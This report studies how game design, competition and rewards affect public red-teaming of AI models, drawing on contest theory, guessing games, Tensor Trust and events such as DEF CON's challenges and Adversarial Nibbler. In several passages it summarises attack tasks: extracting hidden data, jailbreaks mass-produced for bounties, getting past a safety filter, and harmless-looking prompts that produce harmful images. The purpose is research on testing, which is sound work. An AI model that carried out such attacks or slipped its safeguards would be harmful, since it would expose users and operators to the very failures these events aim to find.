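The most obvious attraction of being questioned back is that it gives the tester a contest to win or lose. A tester who answers eight of the system's ten questions correctly has achieved something even without finding a failure. *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) makes a similar case for robots as sparring partners, in the hope of making exercise more enjoyable. In its fencing game, the person scores by holding a bat in a target area while the robot tries to block it. But the person always attacks, so the two compete without switching roles.

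Answering also offers variety. One WinoGAViL player who felt stupid when writing cues for the AI enjoyed solving other people's. A tester may also think it fairer if the system has to ask questions too and its mistakes in asking them count against it. But fair play may not make people more engaged. Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, cite a study in which people were more engaged when a robot cheated than when it played fairly, and another in which men were more engaged when competing with a robot than when cooperating with it, but liked it less. Both studies used playful games, and a cheating robot may become less amusing with repetition.

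The system's questions may also reveal its weaknesses. Suppose it asks what time it is in New York when it is 3 p.m. in London, and marks the tester's answer of 10 a.m. as wrong because its own answer is 8 p.m. It has added five hours instead of subtracting them, so the tester knows to ask more about time zones. Such clues would raise the success rate as well as the time people spend. But a strong model will rarely make such mistakes, and it may repeat a question from its training data. Walsh foresaw machines drawing their questions from a database, and suggested that the judges supply words, such as "toy" and "grass", that each question must use. Testers might also follow up the system's topics and neglect those it never raises.

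### Lost time and embarrassment

In 20 alternating turns, the tester asks 10 questions instead of 20. If 2% of questions expose a failure, the expected number of failures found drops from 0.4 to 0.2. To make up for this, testers would have to play twice as many turns or succeed twice as often.

Testers lose less time if they can answer quickly. If a question takes a minute to write and the system's question takes 20 seconds to answer, the tester asks 45 questions an hour instead of 60. People would then have to stay a third longer to ask as many questions, which for Gandalf's average player would mean about 17 minutes instead of 13. Players would ask many more questions in total if the game kept them for half an hour, but fewer if they enjoyed it more without staying longer.

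Being questioned can also be embarrassing. Kshirsagar and colleagues had 60 people compete with a robot arm at counting the letter G in strings of 20 characters, over ten two-minute rounds. The researchers varied the robot's speed at random. After rounds with a faster robot, people rated their own competence lower and liked the robot less. The robot had this effect just by being fast. A system that asks a tester something they ought to know, and then corrects them, might well be harder to take.

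### A simple contest model

The third danger is that the tester is certain to lose. A small model illustrates how an opponent's strength could affect effort, but its numbers don't come from any experiment.

Suppose a tester plays for a prize worth V against a system of strength s. If the tester puts in effort x, the chance of winning is x ÷ (x + s). Each unit of effort costs the tester one unit, measured on the same scale as the prize. The expected gain is then

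V × x ÷ (x + s) − x.

A little more effort raises the expected prize at the rate sV ÷ (x + s)² and costs 1. The tester should keep adding effort until the two are equal, which happens when (x + s)² = sV. The best effort is therefore

x = √(sV) − s.

This holds for s below V. If s is V or more, even the first bit of effort costs at least as much as it brings in, so the best effort is zero. With V = 4:

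| Strength of the system (s) | Best effort | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 13% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The tester's effort peaks when the system's strength, s, equals V ÷ 4, where V is the prize. At that point the tester has an even chance of winning. Against a weaker system the tester can win without trying so hard, and against a stronger one extra effort improves the chance of winning too little to be worthwhile. A bigger prize increases effort: at s = 3, raising it from 4 to 5.33 brings effort back up to 1.

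The model assumes that the tester knows how strong the system is, cares only about the average gain and gets no pleasure from playing. It also assumes that the system plays equally well whatever the tester does. The formula for the chance of winning was chosen for convenience, and other formulas can give different answers.

To add embarrassment to the model, suppose that losing feels as bad as paying 1 unit. Winning now brings the prize and avoids the embarrassment, so the best effort for a tester who takes part is √(5s) − s. At s = 1, it rises from 1 to 1.24. At s = 3, it would rise from 0.46 to 0.87, but the expected gain would be −0.75, so a sensible tester would not take part. In this version, embarrassment makes people try harder against a system they have a fair chance of beating and drives them away from a strong one. An organiser who measured only the effort of those who stayed would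 think the embarrassment was working well.

### Do people give up against stronger opponents?

The discouragement effect is economists' name for the tendency to try less hard in an uneven contest. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) tested it in a laboratory with 192 people. In each round, two players spent points on lottery tickets for a prize of 200 or, later, 1,000 points. Both players got one ticket per point in even contests, while one of them got two per point in uneven contests.

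In theory, both players should spend about 11% less in the uneven contest, the weaker player because tickets are poor value and the stronger player because winning takes less spending. The weaker players did spend less, by 10.4% for the small prize and 26.5% for the large one, but the stronger players' spending hardly changed. The weaker players' drop for the small prize was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the players, so the evidence of a drop is better for the large prize.

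The performance of a system under test doesn't drop because it is ahead, so the weaker player's response is what matters here. Professional darts provides some evidence from outside the laboratory, and it suits the question because players can't block each other's throws. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 matches played between 2010 and 2020. They measured performance by average three-dart score early in each leg, when both players are trying to score as much as possible. A one-standard-deviation increase in the skill gap lowered the underdog's average by about 0.75 points, from a usual level of 98, and raised the favourite's by about 0.3. The underdog's loss is small, but the average gap between opponents was only about 5 points.

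The best-known study is about golf, and a later reanalysis found weaker evidence for its result. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) found that professionals took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round, and 0.8 more over a tournament, when Tiger Woods was playing. *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) repeated the analysis with nearly the same tournaments and found that highly ranked players took 0.87 more strokes in the first round. Adding tournaments that Brown had left out reduced this to 0.68, and the result became only borderline statistically significant once the analysis allowed for conditions shared by everyone at a tournament, such as the placing of the holes. For whole tournaments, the estimates were a little over one stroke, with a margin of error too wide to rule out zero.

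Babington and colleagues then looked for the same effect around Annika Sörenstam in women's golf and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn. They found no reliable sign that any of the three made highly ranked rivals perform worse, but some of the tests were too imprecise to rule it out. Sörenstam's highly ranked rivals scored 0.57 strokes better when she played, with a standard error of 0.93, so her presence could still have made them a stroke worse. Golf also differs from testing, because a golfer plays against a large field for many prizes, while a tester may face one system with no prize for second place.

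The theory that inequality discourages effort is less solid than economists often assume. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) show that inequality in one-off contests can raise or lower the two players' total effort, depending on how the model represents ability and chance. In one of their examples, giving one player a 10% advantage raises that player's effort from 1 to 1.1 and lowers the other's to 0.91, so the total rises slightly. They also list field studies in which stars lowered rivals' performance in golf and chess but raised it in sprinting and swimming. Their criticism is mainly about total effort, though, and the weaker player in that example still tries less, which is a problem if that player is the tester.

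In the robot experiment, each extra point raised the person's chance of a prize by one percentage point, however fast the robot was. Under that rule, someone interested only in the expected money would have ignored the robot. But people's scores fell by 0.043 points for every point the robot scored. Out of a typical 20 points, they scored 1.7 fewer against the fastest robot, which scored about 45, than against the slowest, which scored about 5.

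The researchers attribute this to fear of disappointment. A fast robot lowers people's hopes of winning the prize, so they have less disappointment to avoid by working hard. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, tested this with another 60 people, for whom the robot's points raised the chance of a prize instead of lowering it. The robot's points no longer discouraged them. People scored 0.023 points more for each robot point, which was not clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two experiments was clear. People's view of their own competence also suffered less than a third as much.

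An organiser can't copy that payment rule unchanged. The robot earned its points by counting letters, but in a question contest the system scores when the tester gets an answer wrong, so a tester paid for the system's points would have a reason to answer badly. The organiser could instead pay only for the tester's own successes.

How organisers describe the system may also affect how hard testers work. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people bid for a prize in a live auction where the loser also had to pay. People bid less after reading that their opponent might be "an AI trained to play optimally", which lowered the median price by 8.8% of the prize's value. Reading that the opponent might be human raised it by 6.7%. Both estimates account for who the opponent really was. The plain label "an AI" had no detectable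 effect.

Bidding less was often wise in that auction, so the result doesn't show that people gave up. The label mostly affected how often they raised their own bid while ahead, and had little effect on how often they bid again when behind. Still, an organiser who wants testers to keep trying probably shouldn't advertise the system as unbeatable.

The laboratory and darts results give some reason to expect testers to try a little less against a stronger opponent. But the mismatches were mild, and in darts the favourites were on average only about 5% better than the underdogs and won two matches in three. A tester whose questions fail 99 times in 100 faces much longer odds, and could react far more strongly than the people in these studies did.

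### Handicaps, matching and ranking

A handicap gives the weaker side an advantage in the scoring. In the contest model, suppose the organiser counts each unit of the tester's effort k times. The chance of winning becomes kx ÷ (kx + s), the same as against a system of strength s ÷ k. With k = 3, a system of strength 3 is as hard to beat as one of strength 1, so effort rises from 0.46 to 1. With k = 12, effort falls back to 0.75 because the contest is now too easy.

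With a handicap, the tester might win a session by finding a single failure, while the system would have to stump the tester on eight questions out of ten. The organiser still gets questions aimed at the strong model. But the handicap costs money, because the tester wins more often. In the example with k = 3, the expected payout rises from 0.54 to 2, so the organiser pays nearly four times as much for about twice the effort.

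Brox and Goller studied darts, where throwing first gives a small advantage that works much like a handicap when the underdog gets it. Underdogs' averages rose by 0.69 points when they threw first, nearly enough to offset the harm from a typical increase in the skill gap. The favourites' averages did not change significantly. The benefit seemed larger in more uneven matches. But players earn the first throw by landing a dart closest to the centre, so some of these underdogs may have been throwing well that day. The researchers adjusted for players' usual ability but couldn't fully adjust for their form in a particular match.

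They also cite an auction experiment in which favouring the weaker bidders encouraged them but made the stronger ones bid less aggressively, which cancelled the benefit. This is less of a worry with an AI system, which has no reason to reduce its effort unless its developer built it to.

Matching by skill would pair each tester with a system they have a fair chance of beating. For most people, that means an older or smaller model, whose failures the developer may already know about. It works better to let the leading model answer at full strength and adjust only the questions it asks, with easier ones for beginners and harder ones for experts. The tester then wins about half of the rounds in which they answer, and the organiser still learns how well the strong model answers the tester's questions.

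Another remedy is to rank testers against one another, so that nobody has to beat the system to win. Babington and colleagues compare this to a foot race against the sprinter Usain Bolt. Amateurs have no reason to try if only the winner gets a prize, but a second prize gives them a reason to race each other. In the contest model, two equally skilled testers competing with each other for a prize of 4 would each put in an effort of 1, however strong the system was. If they had to beat a system of strength 4 to win the same prize, neither would put in any effort.

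Each tester puts in less effort in a larger group. With 20 equally skilled testers and the same prize, each would put in an effort of only 0.19, for a total of 3.8. Splitting them into ten pairs and dividing the prize among the pairs would lower each tester's effort to 0.1 and the total to 2. Small leagues make more sense when skills differ widely, because they give weaker testers someone they can beat.

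A live ranking might also discourage latecomers. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019), a theoretical paper, shows that when contestants can see what earlier ones have done, the early ones work harder to discourage the rest. Total effort rises, but the last contestant does less than if no one could see the others' efforts. An organiser who mainly wants many attempts might accept that, but one who wants fresh ideas from newcomers could hide the scores until the end or start a new ranking every week.

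A ranking also can't separate testers unless enough of them find failures. If 1% of questions produce a failure and each tester asks ten, about 90% of testers will tie at zero. Alternating turns make this worse, because they halve the number of questions each tester asks. The organiser could also score testers' answers to the system's questions, but the ranking would then partly reward general knowledge, and the top-ranked tester might never have found a failure.

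## What have games shown in which the system also asks questions?

People have enjoyed some games in which the system asks questions, and more than a million played one of them within a month. But none of the researchers behind these games randomly assigned testers to a one-way or a two-way version of the same task, so the games can't show whether being questioned makes testers work harder or stay longer.

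### GameArena

*GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) came closest to such an experiment. People played three guessing games against five leading language models of the time. In Akinator, the player thinks of an object and the model tries to guess it. In Taboo, the player tries to get the model to say a secret word without saying it themselves. In Bluffing, the player makes a claim, such as having been to space, and the model decides whether it is true.

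| Game | Who asks | How the player wins | Games won by each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinator | The model, up to 20 yes-or-no questions | The model fails to name the object | 2% to 55% |
| Taboo | The player, up to five questions | The model says the word but doesn't guess that it is the secret | 61% to 67% |
| Bluffing | The model, up to five questions | The model misjudges the claim | 0% to 67% |

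The 2% and the 0% both belong to Mistral Large 2, which often failed to make a guess or give a verdict at all.

Only one side asks questions in each game. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the study, players won 45% of Akinator games and 33% of Bluffing games.

But a model can lose these games without making a mistake. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^20 objects, or about a million, and only if every question splits the remaining candidates in half. A player can win by choosing something obscure or by answering carelessly. In Bluffing, usually only the player knows whether the claim was true, so nobody else can check the result.

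In Taboo, a model can win by being unhelpful. One player got GPT-4o to name a song and a place from *The Lord of the Rings*, but it refused to join the second halves of the two names. This may be why Taboo wins were a poor guide to reasoning ability. Two established reasoning benchmarks ranked the five models in the same order. The Taboo ranking matched theirs on only four of the ten pairs of models, while the Akinator and Bluffing rankings each matched on eight.

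The model's own questions also gave the researchers something to examine that a one-way test doesn't provide. Hu and colleagues replayed each Akinator game and had the model list the likeliest objects after every answer. They then measured how evenly its next question divided the list:

imbalance = |objects with the answer yes − objects with the answer no| ÷ objects on the list

A good question splits the list in half and scores 0. The five models averaged between 0.55 and 0.62. At 0.6, a question divides ten objects into eight and two, so one of the two possible answers rules out only two objects.

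In one game, the player was thinking of an electric guitar. After seven answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro had it at the top of the list. The player then said that the object was not a games console, and the guitar dropped off the list, then returned to the top after the next answer. The player exposed this lapse just by answering a question, but didn't see it. The lists come from the replay, so they may not reflect how the model produced its questions during the game.

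### Did players like being questioned?

Hu and colleagues compared GameArena with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. They paid 100 people to try both platforms. Each participant played at least three rounds of one GameArena game, chosen at random. On average, over 70% liked the games, while 45% enjoyed voting in Chatbot Arena. Over 80% were satisfied with the games and under 40% with Chatbot Arena. More than half said they would like to play the games frequently.

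Since the same people rated both platforms, pay can't explain the difference. But the platforms differ in much more than who asks the questions. GameArena has rules, a secret and a winner, while visitors to Chatbot Arena have to think of something to ask and can't win. People might prefer almost any guessing game to Chatbot Arena, even one in which they asked all the questions.

Because players were randomly assigned to games, a fairer comparison is possible between Taboo, where the player asks the questions, and Akinator and Bluffing, where the model does. The paper charts the ratings for each game, but its text gives only averages over all three and no test of whether the ratings differed between games. Such a test could also easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points in favour of being questioned. If about 33 people played Taboo and 67 played the other two, and 70% of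 people liked each game, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points. Even a clear difference might be due to something else, such as Taboo being harder to win.

The participants also only said how often they would like to play. The study did not follow them to see whether they came back.

Hu and colleagues also report that, in one week, 86.9% of GameArena sessions were usable, compared with 4% of Chatbot Arena conversations. Pay does matter in this comparison, because GameArena's players earned $8 an hour, while Chatbot Arena relied on volunteers, some of whom may only have wanted a free answer. The definition of "usable" also differed. A GameArena session counted if the player finished the game and reported who had won, while a Chatbot Arena conversation counted if the visitor voted at least once.

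A low voting rate may not matter much to a popular website. GameArena collected 2,240 sessions in ten weeks, or 224 a week. At a rate of 4%, Chatbot Arena would get 224 votes from 5,600 conversations, without paying anybody. The study did not measure how many validated failures each platform produces per hour of people's time, which would be more useful to the organiser of a test.

### Two minutes with a stranger

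Either side can question the other in "Human or Not?", a game from the AI company AI21 Labs. Two strangers chat for two minutes, taking turns to send messages of up to 100 characters. Each player then guesses whether the other was a person or a bot. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month and made over 10 million guesses.

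Players were right 68% of the time overall, 73% when the other side was a person and 60% when it was a bot. The researchers searched the conversations for common ways of probing and checked how often each went with a correct verdict on a bot:

| What the player did | Conversations analysed | Bots correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Commented on spelling | 26,000 | 54.7% |
| Talked about social media trends | 50,000 | 55.4% |
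| Asked about personal relationships | 650,000 | about 60% |
| Asked for opinions and preferences | 400,000 | about 60% |
| Was rude or vulgar | 470,000 | 63.6% |
| Asked for things that AI models usually refuse | 32,000 | 64.9% |
| Discussed geopolitical conflicts | 2,500 | 68% |

The most popular questions did no better than average, and hardly anyone brought up wars, the subject with the best results. This suggests that a huge crowd can spend most of its effort on questions that reveal little. It doesn't prove that the subject made the difference, because people who bring up wars may also be better judges. Players saw only a running count of their correct guesses, so they would have had trouble telling which questions had helped.

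The game is also badly suited to finding wrong answers, because its designers made the bots imitate human failings. Some were told to misspell words, be bad at maths or refuse factual questions. When such a bot gets a sum wrong, the player can't tell whether the model behind it could have got it right.

In many of the chats both sides were people, so no system was tested. The three success rates imply that only about four guesses in ten were about a bot, although Jannai and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that players faced one at least half the time. Some players also pretended to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages written by people. Jannai and colleagues had expected this, so they didn't tell players what their partner had guessed, to deny them the satisfaction of passing for a machine. They suggest that a ranking could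 penalise people whom others mistake for bots.

The designers gave the bots different personalities and aims, partly so that regular players would not get bored. One bot played Moses and tried to recruit the player for a journey to the promised land. But the paper does not report how often players returned, and players did not have to register.

The 1.5 million players made ten million guesses, or about 6.7 each, which comes to some 13 minutes of chatting per person. The average player spent about as long on Gandalf, the one-way password game. The two games attracted different players and ran for different periods, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, it is no evidence that people stay longer when the other side can ask questions too.

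### Later Turing-test games

*The Turing Game*, which opened to the public at the Ars Electronica festival in September 2024, puts two people and a chatbot in one conversation where all three can question each other. The two people win only if both identify the chatbot, so each has to convince the other that they are human and gains nothing by pretending to be a bot.

*The Turing Game* (Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people won 76% of the games that ended in a win or a loss, but that in about a quarter of all games, one of the people gave up. Few studies of such games report how often players give up. These players may have found the questioning discouraging, or they may have got tired of waiting for a slow stranger to type. Testing a one-way version with the same players would help to tell which.

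The game has no time limit. More than half of the games lasted over three minutes and some lasted 25 minutes, so some people will keep questioning much longer than "Human or Not?" allows. People's win rate rose with time and levelled off after about three minutes.

Other recent games give the human a smaller part. In the "Enhanced Turing Test" from *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), one person questions an AI and another person in separate windows. Both people earn a bonus if the questioner identifies the AI, so the second person again has a reason to play honestly. The speech game in *Human or Machine?* (2026) has points and a leaderboard, but its players only listen to recorded dialogues and judge whether one speaker is a machine.

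UC San Diego runs a public game that assigns players' roles at random. The interrogator has up to five minutes to question a person and an AI and decide which is which. The human witness answers the questions and tries to seem human. Because the roles are random, the university could test whether being questioned affects how often people return by comparing return rates for the two roles. However, the questioner in this game is another person, not the system under test.

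UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes models that pass as human in conversations of five or even 15 minutes. A player who can't tell a machine from a person will still guess right about half the time, so the game never becomes as discouraging as one with a 1% success rate. However, the organiser no longer learns anything from the wins.

### Games in which people swap roles

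In another group of games, people take turns challenging each other rather than trading challenges with a system. Google researchers built *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) to collect claims for testing fact-checking systems. In one half of the game, players wrote a true or false claim based on a Wikipedia page. In the other half, they saw two claims by other people, one true and one false, and had to pick out the false one.

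The authors and the voter share a pot of 120 points, and the voter's share shrinks by one point a second. The voter can also take hints, each of which uses up 30 seconds. A voter who takes two hints and then immediately answers correctly gets about 60 points, and the authors get the other 60. If the voter answers wrongly, nobody gets anything from the pot. So an author does best with a claim that the voter can work out, but only slowly and with help. A claim that would baffle everybody earns nothing, which discourages unfair questions without a separate penalty. CommonsenseQA 2.0 also had players alternate between writing and checking, but gave them fixed points for each.

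Voters chose correctly about 80% of the time, so they usually won. They also learned from voting what makes a claim difficult before they wrote their own. The players produced 12,968 claims, which contained fewer give-away phrases than an older collection called FEVER. A model that saw the claims without evidence correctly classified 79% of FEVER claims but 62% of these. The difference can't be attributed to the exchange of roles alone, because FEVER's claims were written without a game. Eisenschlos and colleagues tested the game on Google employees and paid some participants a fee that did not depend on their results. They don't report how many people played or how many returned.

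The FM2 claims also aged quickly, and by 2022 they were harder for skilled people than for skilled models on the AdvScore measure. People had written them to fool other people, with only a simple search program to show authors which evidence it could find. A game between people can keep both sides evenly matched indefinitely, but its questions won't necessarily be hard for a system that is better than both players.

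*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each player has an imaginary bank account guarded by a language model and writes the model's instructions. Players also try to talk their way past the models guarding other people's accounts. If an attack succeeds, the attacker takes part of the owner's balance. If it fails, the owner gets a small reward. The best players soon began robbing beginners repeatedly with the same attack, so the researchers sorted accounts into three ranks and handicapped anyone attacking a lower-ranked account, for example by banning vowels.

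Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed eight months of play in Tensor Trust. 3,244 people made 415,644 attacks on others, an average of 128 each, and 7.9% succeeded. The average Gandalf player in the five-week trial sent 18 prompts. A few heavy players may account for much of the difference, and Tensor Trust attackers could look for a weakly guarded account. But the game shows that some people will put up with more than nine failures in ten when they can choose their targets and have something of their own to protect.

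Losing did not seem to put people off. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference in later attacks between owners whose defences failed and owners whose defences held. The chance that an owner attacked somebody else within a week differed by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.32. This comparison is a better test than how often owners returned within a week of a successful attack on them, which was only 27% of cases, because many of these accounts were rarely used anyway.

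This is some evidence that being beaten doesn't drive testers away, at least in a game where people expect to be robbed now and then. It may not apply to a tester who gets a question wrong in front of the system. Only 17% of the attacks came within an hour of the owner doing anything in the game, so many owners may never have noticed their loss. They were also beaten by another player, whose success they might hope to match.

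Being attacked did not turn many people into attackers either. Only 77 of the 3,244 attackers had received an attack before they made their first. People who were already attacking did learn from their losses, though. The game showed owners every attack against them, and about 23% of the successful attacks the researchers traced used wording the attacker had first received from someone else. An organiser who lets testers swap roles may get more attempts, but also more copies of the same attempt.

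### Models that question one another

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) describes a contest that involves no people. Language models take turns setting questions, and every model has to answer all of them, including its own. Each question is a short computer program, and the models have to predict what it will print. The setter also supplies nine wrong answers to choose from. Running the program gives the right answer, so the contest needs no human validators. Each new question must differ enough from the setter's previous ones, which stops a model from repeating a trick.

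Requiring models to answer their own questions is useful because it shows whether they understood what they were asking. Some models clearly didn't. Claude Haiku 3.5 produced no questions that it could answer reliably. When Gould and colleagues kept only questions that were usually answered correctly by the model that wrote them, four of the other five models did best, relative to their rivals, on their own questions.

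A human tester in a two-way contest should expect the same. A system that sets questions it can answer will tend to ask about what it does well, such as predicting a program's output, which few people could do as well as a leading model. If a right answer earns both sides the same points, the tester will probably lose by a wide margin. The organiser could limit the system to subjects the tester chooses, but the questions would be somewhat less varied.

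The scoring in SKATE may not have encouraged the models to set difficult questions. Under the instructions, a model earned one point for a valid question and one for each correct answer, but nothing extra for a question that others got wrong. An easy question therefore earned its setter as many points as a hard one, and its only disadvantage was that it helped rivals score. Even so, two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, set questions that their rivals found harder as the contest went on.

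Gould and colleagues also showed that the question setter doesn't have to be the stronger side. Questions from four weaker models were enough to rank two stronger ones, and the order barely changed when the stronger models also set questions. This is encouraging for human testers facing a more knowledgeable system, provided that the answers can be checked without relying on the tester's own knowledge. But the researchers acknowledge that all the models in a contest may share a blind spot that none of their questions test, and that a model able to run code would solve all of these questions immediately.

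## Who takes part in one-off public red-teaming events, and how much do they contribute?

Public red-teaming events bring in many people for a few days or weeks, so the organiser doesn't have to keep them for long. Attendance is a poor measure of how much they contribute, because some people enrol and never start, some try but report nothing, and some report failures that validators reject. Few organisers publish figures for each stage.

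### DEF CON, August 2023

The Generative Red Team Challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas was the first public event of its kind, according to the White House official Mislove (2023) in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. AI Village, SeedAI and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran it, and leading AI companies supplied eight language models. A week beforehand, the organisers expected more than 3,000 people (Business Wire, *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*). About 2,500 queued before the doors opened, and 2,244 took part over two and a half days, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*.

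*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* describes a contest in which contestants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, such as making the model get a sum wrong or invent a US law. Contestants held 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 6,384 of them for grading. Graders accepted 2,702, which is 42% of submissions and 15% of conversations. The slides give the share of submissions accepted as 45.39%, which doesn't match their own totals. The average was 1.2 accepted submissions per person, but the slides don't show how many people had none.

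The winner had 21 submissions accepted, and the next two had 19 and 18. Each received a graphics card worth $4,500. Twenty-one successes in one session would mean one every two and a half minutes, so some people probably queued more than once. Each accepted submission would have taken about 42 minutes of testing on average if everyone had used exactly one full session, or 83 minutes if everyone had used two.

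SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, about a tenth of the participants. Some people came to the conference just for the challenge, including a student from Long Beach (Michigan Public, 2023). The organisers wanted a broad public because they were interested in social harms as well as security. But testers chose their own tasks, and the most popular, extracting a hidden credit card number, drew 2,350 conversations. The task on false information about citizens' rights drew only 275. The least popular task, showing that a model treated a minority and a majority group inconsistently, drew 191. An organiser who wants a diverse crowd to test for bias may therefore have to assign tasks or award more points for the neglected ones.

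Graders accepted 76% of the submissions on faulty maths, 61% of those on invented geography and 45% of those on legal misinformation, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. Testers chose which attempts to submit, so these rates overstate how often the 2023 models failed when someone tried to make them fail.

Short sessions let more people take part but leave them little time to learn. An undated telecoms-industry contest, GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, allowed only 25 minutes per model. The linguists who entered the 2022 reading-comprehension contest needed several sessions to become good at fooling the model, and someone who takes part in a single session doesn't get that practice.

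### Paying for documented flaws

In August 2024, the organisers took almost the opposite approach, offering one model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and a $10,000 bounty pool. Testers had to write a report showing that the model did not behave as its documentation claimed. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) says that 495 people took part and wrote 200 reports, and it gives the total payout as $7,400. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives $7,850, shared by 48 people, or about one participant in ten.

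A panel from the Allen Institute and its partner, UL Research Institutes, judged each report on whether the flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, typically because the tester had shown only one bad reply. The model's replies are partly random, so a single bad one may be due to chance, and the panel wanted evidence of systematic failure.

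Testers were frustrated, so during the first day the panel added a $50 bounty for an interesting single failure and kept the $500 bounty for a systematic one. Testers then began mass-producing jailbreaks to collect the $50, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying it for jailbreaks.

McGregor and colleagues follow one security engineer through these changes. He was annoyed when the panel rejected his single failures, encouraged by the $50 bounties, then annoyed again when his jailbreaks no longer qualified. After several talks with the panel, he won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid. The researchers believe he would have given up without the small payments. They may be right, but they have no comparison group, and he also had a lot of personal coaching.

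That coaching was expensive. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small peer review and say the event would have failed without staff and volunteers who helped testers in person. The bounties came to only $37 per report, so the experts' time may well have cost more.

Some reports also revealed more about the set-up than about the model. During the event, the organisers discovered that the way they had connected OLMo's safety filter made it more permissive than they had expected. A tester who got past the filter had found a real failure of that system, but other products built on OLMo would not necessarily share it.

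### From enrolment to validated failure

In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran an online event for the ARIA pilot of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 did. The tasks were to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the design but doesn't report how many of the 457 tested anything or how many failures they found.

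Enrolment can be a poor guide to how many people take part. Only 43% of registrants were active in HackerOne's ten-day contest in 2025, according to b3rt0ll0 z4nn (2025) of Hack The Box, which co-organised it. At that rate, ARIA would have had about 200 active testers. But the contest counted people as active only if they solved at least one task, so the other registrants include both people who never turned up and people who tried and failed. An organiser worried about discouraging testers would want to know the size of each group.

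Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024, partly in person and partly online. Participants tested four language models for bias and stereotypes in English and regional languages. More than 350 people from nine countries took part, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), which leaves the results to a later report. According to a participants' account from the University of Tokyo (2024), the organisers cited DEF CON as an important influence but held a day of training first, to give testers shared concepts and practices.

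Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge run by Google researchers with several universities, offers the most complete figures. Testers looked for prompts that seem harmless but make an image generator produce something harmful, such as a request for a person asleep in a pool of red paint, which may produce what looks like a corpse. In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pairs of prompt and image (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, *Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024).

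Five professional raters checked each pair. A majority judged 789 of the prompts harmless, and about 470 of those had produced an image that most raters did not consider safe. So roughly 31% of all submissions were what the challenge was meant to collect. Many of the rest showed a harmful image, but the raters thought the prompt had asked for it.

| Event | Enrolled | Took part | People who submitted | Submissions | Accepted or validated |
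|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | – | 2,244 | – | 6,384 | 2,702 |
| DEF CON 2024 | – | 495 | – | 200 | – (48 people paid) |
| ARIA pilot, 2024 | 457 | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore, 2024 | – | over 350 | – | – | – |
| Adversarial Nibbler, first round | – | 214 | 88 | 1,518 | about 470 |

(A dash means that the accounts named above give no figure.)

These averages obscure large differences between testers. The median Nibbler tester tried seven prompts. One person tried about 7,161, nearly 60% of all prompts, and supplied about 37% of the submissions. To keep this tester from dominating their analysis, Quaye and colleagues used a random sample of 147 of the tester's submissions and repeated the analysis ten times with different samples.

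A submission earned 0.2 points for each rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe. To encourage variety, the organisers multiplied each tester's total by a creativity score based on how widely their prompts ranged. Testers competed for places on a public leaderboard and could write up their work for a workshop. These rewards suited students and researchers, whom the organisers also recruited through six college hackathons. The rewards evidently motivated one tester very strongly, but most testers submitted no more than a handful of prompts.

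### Recruiting testers in Africa and India

Judging by visits to the website, over 70% of first-round testers were in North America or Europe and almost none were in Africa. For the second round, from October 2023 to January 2024, the organisers went to sub-Saharan Africa. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes talks at developer conferences in Ghana and Nigeria, webinars, office hours and a gathering in Lagos. Themed challenges and rewards for milestones gave testers smaller goals than a place on the leaderboard. Of the 111 participants, 83 came from the region, representing 14 countries, and the round added about 3,000 examples.

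An outsider would not have recognized some of these failures. For example, a few participants objected to an image of a cat's eye because people where they live associate cats with witchcraft. However, only 127 of the 3,716 prompts, about 3%, used African languages.

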